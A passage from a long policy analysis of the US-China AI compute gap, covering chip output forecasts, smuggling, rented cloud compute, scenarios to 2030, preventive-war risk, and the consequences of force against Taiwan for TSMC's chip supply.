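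Market share by number of chips also doesn't account for differences in speed. If nine of every ten chips bought in China were Ascend 950s and the tenth were a smuggled Nvidia B300, which is 6.75 times as fast, Chinese chips would make up 90% of purchases but only 57% of the compute.

A market survey counts the Ascend 910C as a domestic product, although China could not have made it alone. Engineers who took one apart found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. To judge how long its industry would last without foreign supplies, Beijing has to use the lower figures in the table. Those figures show that China is still far from self-sufficient in AI chips, whatever its companies' market share.

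### How earlier forecasts have fared

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two forecasts of Huawei's output. The median forecast follows the high end of public estimates, and the aggressive forecast is double that.

| Year | McGuire's median | McGuire's aggressive case | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 to 812,000 |
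| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | None yet |

The case McGuire considered very aggressive was right for 2025, and the 2026 estimate is halfway between the two cases. The US Commerce Department was further off, saying in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis came closest, forecasting 805,000 Ascends, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

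Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. IFP collected estimates of Huawei's output that ranged from the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Epoch AI's newer estimate is equivalent to about 220,000, if one B300 counts as four H100s, as IFP's figures roughly imply. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from September 2025, reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Huawei will probably make fewer 910Cs than that, but far more than 600,000 Ascend chips in total.

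Many forecasters expected the HBM shortage to hold Huawei back sooner than it did. Huawei had about 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC and a large stock of Korean memory, and in 2026 it began selling a chip that needs no HBM. The stockpiles were a one-off, so forecasts for 2028 aren't necessarily too low just because those for 2025 were. The chip without HBM is better evidence that Huawei can design around a shortage.

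McGuire forecast Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's much more accurately. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei would produce 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4%. Huawei made more chips than most people expected, but Nvidia's chips improved so quickly that the ratio hardly changed.

McGuire and IFP both misjudged Beijing's willingness to restrict chip imports. McGuire thought its refusal to import Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived or limited if Beijing cared about falling further behind. A year later, Beijing was still delaying imports of chips far better than the H20.

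### Licensed, smuggled and rented compute

China's own factories supply only part of its compute. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October, which would be about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. An H200 has roughly the computing power of an H100. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong would add about two thirds as much compute as Huawei makes in a year. McGuire had considered a scenario in which China received 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have given it more compute than it could make in a year until at least 2028.

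Smuggling has probably supplied more. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so there is fairly direct evidence for the low end of the range, while the higher figures are inferred. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

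Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay from May 2026, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range would be several times what China owns. A ChinaTalk writer added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented compute and got a total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies needed for their work and got 2.8 million. The colleague concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, but 9 million rented H100-equivalents looks very unlikely.

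| Compute available to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Owned through legal purchase or domestic production, end of 2025 | About 1 million |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented from American cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk's totals, 2026 | 2.7 million and 2.8 million |

The first row is a rough calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it, excluding smuggled chips.

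The main American cloud companies had about 16 million, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million for China, an installed gap of about six to one. Without rented compute, China would have had about 1.7 million, and the gap would have been more than nine to one. Washington could therefore widen the gap to that extent just by enforcing its new rule on remote access, and much faster than by restricting chipmaking tools.

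### Compute added in a year and compute installed

IFP's figures for 2026 show a far larger gap than six to one because they count only compute added during the year. IFP assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, with three quarters going to buyers in the United States, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China.

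That ratio is very sensitive to small flows of chips. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, China would gain about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its own factories made, and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall to 4 or less. In IFP's most extreme export scenario, China would add 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States. The ratio of 31 also depends on IFP's low estimate of Chinese production, and doubling that estimate would halve the ratio.

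The ratio of US to Chinese installed compute moves slowly towards the ratio of new compute the two countries add, because chips from earlier years still count. Suppose the United States starts with six times China's installed compute and doubles its own in a year.

| US compute added, as a multiple of China's | Installed gap a year later |
|---|---|
| 31 times | 10 times |
| 11.7 times | 7.9 times |
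| 4 times | 4.8 times |

China therefore needs to add at least a sixth as much compute as the United States does each year to keep a sixfold gap in installed compute from widening. That amount is rising quickly, as the compute of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Four paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares installed compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version with slow Chinese chip production and one with fast production.

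| American rules | Chinese output | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Reason to hurry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Fast growth | 7 times | 3 times | No, the gap narrows |
| Looser | Slow growth | 7 times | 5 times | No, the gap narrows |
| Strict | Fast growth | 12 times | 5 times | Only if the years around the peak are decisive |
| Strict | Slow growth | 12 times | 17 times | Yes, if the lead brings lasting power |

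The computing gap is still widening in 2030 only if enforcement is strict and Chinese chipmaking grows slowly. On the other three paths, China would be in a better position in 2030 than in 2027, which favours waiting. With strict enforcement and fast growth, however, the gap doubles before it shrinks. A leader who expected AI to settle the contest by 2028 would worry about that peak and be little reassured by the later narrowing.

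If American installed compute doubled every year from 2027 to 2030, it would grow eightfold, and even on the slow path China's would grow about 5.6-fold. To reach the fast path under strict rules, China's would have to grow about 19-fold, from ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million H100-equivalents to roughly 50 million. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei making at most 18 million in 2030. Unless American growth slows or other Chinese makers expand enormously, strict enforcement would be more likely to widen the gap than narrow it. Past forecasts for Huawei have been too low, though, so this conclusion is uncertain.

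But Washington would have to keep up strict enforcement for years. The November rule on remote access was a step in that direction. That month Washington also blacklisted seven South-East Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group still considers a muddled middle path most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House keep the United States from committing either way.

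In Rhodium Group's figures, strict rules widen the 2030 gap from 5 times to 17 times if Chinese growth is slow, and from 3 times to 5 times if it is fast. The United States keeps a large lead even under the looser rules, partly because controls on chipmaking tools stay in place and partly because its companies spend so much more. Goujon and colleagues found that American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. As McGuire points out, the controls cause some of that difference, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy for data centres.

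The two conditions for a widening gap tend to go together. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, for example, it would both tighten enforcement and slow Chinese factories. Beijing can also influence the outcome by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, if Washington still allows it. The largest unknown is how much HBM CXMT will produce. That should become much clearer during 2027 and 2028, so if Beijing is unsure which path it is on, it would learn a lot by waiting a year or two.

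## Whether an AI lead becomes lasting power

Even if the computing gap widens, China may not suffer a large and lasting loss of power. A country with six times as many chips as its rival could have only slightly better models, or its armed forces could take a decade to start using far better ones.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. As of December 2026, they are still some months behind the models that American companies have released. The full lag is longer because the leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

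A sixfold gap in compute can amount to a lag of months because AI improves quickly. Developers keep using more compute to train models, and better methods get more from each chip. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 imply that, together, these trends multiplied the effective compute behind the best models by at least ten each year. At that pace, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level about nine months later. The lag in months is 12 × log₁₀ of the gap, so it grows much more slowly than the gap.

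| US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months |
| 6 | 9 months |
| 12 | 13 months |
| 17 | 15 months |

In Rhodium Group's four paths, the compute gap in 2030 ranges from 3 to 17 times. By this calculation, China's models would be about nine months further behind on its worst path than on its best. The calculation assumes that developers in both countries know the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to their best models. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, a sixfold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months, though AI would advance less in each of those months.

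Chinese developers have also become good at training with few chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips less than two months and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which also need compute. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them to far more chips.

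Another way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. According to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Distillation can shorten the lag but is unlikely to put China ahead, and it works only on models that Chinese developers can access.

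The lag in months also understates the American advantage, because a country needs compute to run models as well as to train them. If China had a model as good as America's but a sixth of the chips, it could run only about a sixth as many copies to write code or analyse satellite images. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney notes that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

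### From models to military and economic strength

The American research organisation RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as five related races, including developing AGI, turning AI into military power and adopting it across the economy. A country could win the race to develop AGI and still do badly in the others.

James Fearon, whose theory of the commitment problem underlies the closing-window argument, explains why an AI lead might not become military power in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If an AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, people would still have to build the factories and settle many small design questions, often with colleagues who want different things. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon thinks the largest military gains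 may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, and that this probably depends more on how well its society and government work than on AI itself.

A lead in compute might therefore be worth less in war than it appears. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which leaves junior officers free to decide how to carry out orders. Mass depends heavily on factories, which China has in large numbers.

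China's armed forces are also not waiting for AGI. According to *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they want to integrate Chinese language models across their command and intelligence systems. For much of this work, a model seven months behind the best may be good enough.

The economic effects could be larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Over half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If that happened in one country first, its economy could pull far ahead. Sceptics reply that procurement and production would slow the use of even brilliant ideas.

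### Nuclear weapons and the defence of Taiwan

Fearon doubts that even an enormous AI lead would let one nuclear power dominate another. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade because it might lose several cities. An American government with AGI would face the same danger from China unless it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop every weapon that China launched in reply.

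Either task would require thousands of machines and people to work almost perfectly the first time. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that an AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. China would also have time to respond by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or hiding weapons at sea. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can reason about this. They write that speculating whether superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

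If Fearon is right, AGI would not let the United States conquer China or dictate to it on matters of survival. But Taiwan is different because China does not govern the island and would have to take it. Fearon accepts that AI could decide fights over territory that matters less to a nuclear power than its own survival. He notes that skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, whose defenders had no nuclear weapons.

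AI could help either side in a war over Taiwan. Fearon writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. But he guesses that once several countries have AGI, it will favour defenders on land, because attackers expose themselves when they move. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea even at the strait's narrowest point.

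China's chance of taking Taiwan could then fall as AI spread, even if China had as many chips as the United States. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have some reason to act sooner, but export controls would not have created that reason and lifting them would not remove it.

### Whether a temporary lead could become permanent

A country that is seven months behind in AI will normally reach today's frontier in seven months. The argument that it might never catch up depends on AI that does AI research. In Delaney's account, a company that automated this research could use its models to design better ones, which would design still better ones. A small lead might quickly grow into what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could resist the leader militarily.

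How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader's capability doubles every 14 months, a follower seven months behind has about 70% of that capability. If the doubling time falls to seven months, the follower has half, and if it falls to one month, the follower has less than 1%. China's models could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall much further behind in capability.

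Two findings from November 2026 suggest that AI research has begun to speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI that helps with the research. If all the leading American AI developers had sped up as much, a seven-month lag would now mean about as much as a 14-month lag did before.

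The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

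If these forecasts are right, Beijing would have very little time. But they rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may be easier to automate than deciding what to research. Neither finding covers how long armies and factories would need to make use of better models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. This suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least part of what it has learned.

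The opposing view is that AI's benefits will arrive gradually and unevenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would have to check AI's discoveries and manufacturers would have to make the products, so many advantages would take years to appear. On this view, no country would gain control over the others in a single moment.

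In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe likewise expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time. They cite DeepSeek's models as evidence that export controls have not stopped the United States and China from moving towards rough parity. METR's finding weakens their case a little, because faster progress makes even a short lead more valuable.

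Fast progress alone would not make a lead permanent. If progress slowed, perhaps because AI reached some physical or economic limit, the follower would start to catch up. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to keep improving indefinitely or use its temporary advantage to hold the follower back. Delaney expects that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up its economy and then its armed forces. The United States would have to choose to do this, and Delaney notes that it might judge the consequences too severe, especially if some of China's nuclear weapons could survive.

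### When a preventive attack is most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most detailed study of whether AGI could lead to preventive war. It examines three scenarios and identifies four variables that determine the risk. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes and summarises a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

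The risk depends partly on the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. It is greatest if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to get there to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to have time to catch up. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to the first case, while Mazarr describes the second.

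Leaders also have to consider whether an attack would work. Burdette and Demelash recommend that countries that depend on very large data centres spread them out, protect them and build spares, so that losing a few would not stop AGI development. But an attacker might think it easier to slow all the American AI companies by attacking TSMC's plants in Taiwan than by attacking the companies' many data centres one by one.

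The decision to attack would also depend on the expected consequences, above all the risk of escalation. According to the passages Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed force could stop an irrevocable shift in power without causing a general war. An attack on Taiwan would obviously risk war with the United States. A cyberattack or covert sabotage against American data centres might carry less risk, so a leader who wanted to delay AGI would have alternatives to an invasion.

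The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both armed conflict and excessive demands that a stronger rival might make later. Delaney doubts that American promises could do much to reassure Beijing. This difficulty is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and is in a stronger position to fight, whereas a state that is behind would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger.

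By this reasoning, the country to watch most closely is the one that develops AGI first, which at present would probably be the United States. China would then be the country that might attack to stop a rival's monopoly, which is the less likely kind of attack. However, the finding only compares the two risks and does not estimate the probability of either. It also covers only attacks intended to affect AGI, and China has other reasons to want Taiwan.

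The danger also depends on the speed of AI progress. Delaney argues that if the United States went from ordinary AI to superintelligence very quickly, China might not notice in time to react. If the transition were very slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Only a transition lasting months or years would leave China's leaders both frightened and able to act, and an invasion of Taiwan would take longer to prepare than a cyberattack.

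### How convinced a leader would have to be

In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how fast it is approaching. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks countries will need more than a few years to integrate it widely. But he thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss could be as desperate as Japan's leaders were in 1941. Leaders who thought AGI was distant, or just another useful technology, would not think their chance to act was running out, even if American companies were about to build it.

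In the earlier worked example of preventive war, a Chinese leader would prefer war only if they saw more than a 44% chance that AI will soon make it impossible for China to threaten a war over Taiwan. With d = 0.9, c = 3 and an even chance of winning today, war now is worth 2. Peace is worth up to 2.8 if AI changes nothing. If China will soon be unable to threaten war, peace is worth at most 1, which is what China could be offered this year. With a probability q of that loss, peace is worth up to 2.8 − 1.8q, which falls below 2 when q is above 44%.

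That probability combines three beliefs: that AGI will arrive soon, that it will be decisive in a war over Taiwan, and that the United States will keep its lead long enough to benefit. A leader who considered each of these 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the combined chance at 34% and wait. At 80% each, the combined chance would be 51% and war would look better. Fairly small differences of opinion about AI could therefore reverse the decision in this model, which leaves out much of what a real leader would consider.

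The example also assumes that China would keep Taiwan for good if it won. But if AGI were decisive, an American government that had it could presumably force China to give the island back. The more powerful a Chinese leader expects AGI to be, the less he should value an early conquest, unless the war also prevents or greatly delays American AGI. Someone who believes the strongest version of the chip argument should therefore care more about stopping Taiwan's chip production than about governing the island.

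Uncertainty about AI could make leaders more cautious or more frightened. Vaynman and Volpe expect doubts about the size or durability of a lead to discourage dramatic action. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, because governments could misjudge each other's progress. The two views may apply to different leaders. If a leader already thinks AGI is unlikely to matter, uncertainty is another reason to wait, but it may not reassure a leader who expects the worst.

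American rhetoric can influence these beliefs. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming, lasting advantage is a serious security risk. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for it. He admits that Washington has little control over such overselling, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investors. Clark describes a related dilemma in which officials need to understand how powerful AI might become, but the more convinced they are of its power, the more tempting a preventive attack could look.

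### What Beijing appears to believe

Available evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not expect AGI to bring a sudden defeat. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese views agree on this. According to him, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They also expect open models, which anyone can download and adapt, to win China influence abroad in the long run.

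Official policy is consistent with that description, as is Beijing's reluctance to import H200s. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. It aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with these priorities could fall some way behind in frontier models and still think its strategy was working.

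Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current approach to language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to build it. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy it and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Neither belief would give them a reason to attack Taiwan early.

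Some powerful people in China take AGI seriously. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be a step towards artificial superintelligence. Company leaders do not decide on war, but they may influence the officials who do. The armed forces have their own interest in AI. CNAS writes that Beijing sees it as a chance to disrupt American military superiority, which is a different motive from fear of falling behind.

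All of this is weak evidence about the few people who would decide whether to attack. Most of it is foreign analysts' impressions of Chinese experts, whose views may differ from those of Xi Jinping and his senior commanders. Public plans are also inconclusive, because a government could promote AI in factories while privately worrying about American AGI. It might even emphasize factories to hide that worry, since the patient strategy Harithas describes for CSIS includes hiding China's progress.

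The evidence could also go out of date quickly. Mazarr wrote in early 2026, before METR published its finding on faster research at Anthropic, and he accepts that a single, obvious threshold in AI could change Chinese views. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that Beijing would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. That estimate is partly a forecast of Beijing's beliefs, because he expects China to become much more aware of AI's importance in the coming years.

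## What force against Taiwan would do to chip supply

A Chinese leader who feared that AI would decide the contest with the United States would have reason to attack Taiwan early only if force could change the outcome. China might increase its own compute by capturing TSMC's plants, or limit America's by cutting off the supply of chips. It would be hard to do both, because the surest ways to stop the chips would also damage the plants.

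### Capturing the plants

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, explains why he was probably right. TSMC's customers design their chips with American or British software. TSMC then uses Dutch machines to print the designs onto very pure silicon, with chemicals that mostly come from a few Japanese companies. These suppliers have so far followed American restrictions on China, presumably because they would rather lose Chinese customers than anger the American government.

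Some of these inputs would run out sooner than others. Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing chips, spoil within months, so a plant cannot stockpile enough to run for years. EUV machines need regular servicing and spare parts from ASML, and without parts they would stop before long. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could also disable them remotely if China invaded. Software is probably a smaller obstacle, since Huawei has already designed AI chips that TSMC made.

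The staff may be the hardest part to capture. Soldiers can't easily force engineers to do good work, even if they can make them show up. Collins and Erickson expect that some employees would refuse to work under Beijing's control and that others might quietly sabotage equipment. Many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are. Chipmaking also requires committed workers, and SMIC's yields are low even with a willing workforce.

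China would still learn something from the plants. Its engineers could take EUV machines apart, and some of TSMC's staff would probably cooperate. But China would need years to turn that knowledge into chips, which is little use to a leader who fears losing the AI race by 2028. In the meantime nobody would receive TSMC's output, so a botched capture would have much the same effect as denial.

### A quarantine or a forced sale

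China might get working plants if it took control of TSMC without invading. Collins and Erickson imagine how this could happen. In May 2027, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships and aircraft stop at mainland ports and airports for inspection. Insurers warn shippers to stay away, and Taiwan runs short of food and fuel. Xi assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that shipments to and from its plants are safe.

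By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors and SMIC then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the deal closes. The stake would cost about $153 billion, which is less than a year of TSMC's revenue at the second-quarter 2026 rate of $40.2 billion a quarter (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

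Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely. A quarantine is a harder case than an invasion because the staff are still at work, the machines are intact, and the United States would have to fire the first shot to break it. Washington could instead ban exports of tools and materials to TSMC, but that would eventually stop the plants that American companies rely on. Beijing could make such a ban more unpopular by continuing to sell chips to those companies. Collins and Erickson think TSMC matters several times as much as Russian oil, and they point out that American policymakers had avoided serious sanctions on that oil for fear of the economic effects at home.

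If the sale went through, American export controls would lose much of their effect. Beijing could also forbid TSMC to invest in its Arizona plants and have new ones built in mainland China instead. The controls make owning TSMC more valuable to China, because China would gain less from owning the company if it could buy TSMC's best chips.

Taiwan has ways to prevent such a sale. Its National Development Fund is already TSMC's largest shareholder, and a "golden share" would let the government veto a takeover. American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei when Collins and Erickson wrote, so US authorities might be able to freeze or cancel a coerced purchase. TSMC's workers could also resist a new owner.

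A forced sale would reduce American compute only if Beijing then diverted chips from American buyers, which would give Washington much less reason to keep supplying the plants. Production would therefore continue only if both governments allowed it. Beijing would gain a great deal of bargaining power but might never get the chips.

### Stopping the supply

China could deny other countries Taiwan's chips much more easily than it could capture the plants in working order. It could stop the plants by cutting off Taiwan's fuel, damaging its power grid or keeping ships away, and even a failed invasion would probably interrupt production. Denying others these chips is therefore one of the few benefits China could get from a war it lost.

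*Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), an essay in the online publication Lawfare, gives the most direct account of why Beijing might want this. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls may have weakened the silicon shield by cutting off China's access to Taiwan's best chips. The United States has a narrow lead in AI models that depends largely on those chips.

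If Chinese leaders decided that this lead was about to become insurmountable, they could see an attack as a way to both unify with Taiwan and make the AI contest more equal. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is increasingly willing to disrupt American supply chains. They add that this leverage may fade, and that Beijing could then consider more drastic steps.

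Their most original point is that cutting off Taiwan will do less to slow American AI once TSMC's foreign plants can meet more of American demand. A leader who wanted to deny the United States chips would therefore have to act before then. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

Export controls matter here because they leave China with less of its own chip supply at risk during this window. They did not create the window. Washington would probably want more chip plants at home even without the controls, because an earthquake or a blockade could cut off the supply from Taiwan.

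Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also list several dates that fall close together. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028, and some AI executives expect AGI within a few years. These dates could increase tension, but most have nothing to do with chips, and an attack timed for an American election would be what Levy calls opportunism.

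Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, and they do not predict a war. China's economy is weak, its military has little combat experience, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its forces. Chinese leaders may also think that Americans exaggerate the importance of AGI. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see a danger that further American progress and talk of AI dominance could change Beijing's mind.

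*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even give China a decisive advantage. As evidence, it notes that China invests about as much in chip manufacturing every year as the United States committed under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 subsidy law.

The first part of that claim is probably right, because American companies buy most of the AI chips made in Taiwan. The second part is right only if China could expand its own production quickly after starting a war. Money alone would not be enough, because Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory and depend on foreign tools.

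The same paper describes sabotaging a rival's AI projects as relatively easy. If that is right, China could slow American AI without fighting over Taiwan.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

How soon China loses the ability to deny the United States chips by using force against Taiwan depends mostly on TSMC's expansion in Arizona. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion there, which should pay for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reported that President Trump gave the total as $365 billion on 4 December and that TSMC corrected him the same day.

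TSMC labels most generations of its technology in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the company's production dates, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the schedule for installing equipment.

| Chip plant in Arizona | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
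| First (4 nm) | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third (2 nm and its successor, A16) | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date given |
| Fifth | Construction began in December 2026 | No date given |

Packaging is further behind. In 2026, TSMC made its first Arizona-made dies for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, but still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). If Taiwan's packaging plants closed now, many of the dies from Arizona would be unusable until they could be packaged elsewhere.

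TSMC began building its own packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Nellis and Cherney of Reuters that the company aimed to offer its main packaging technology for AI chips there before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, may start sooner. James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that Amkor would finish its first Arizona factory in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028.

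TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). By September, customers had committed to more than the first phase of Amkor's Arizona campus could handle, so Amkor announced a second phase that would almost triple the campus's cleanroom space. The second phase is expected to be finished at the end of 2029, according to Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026).

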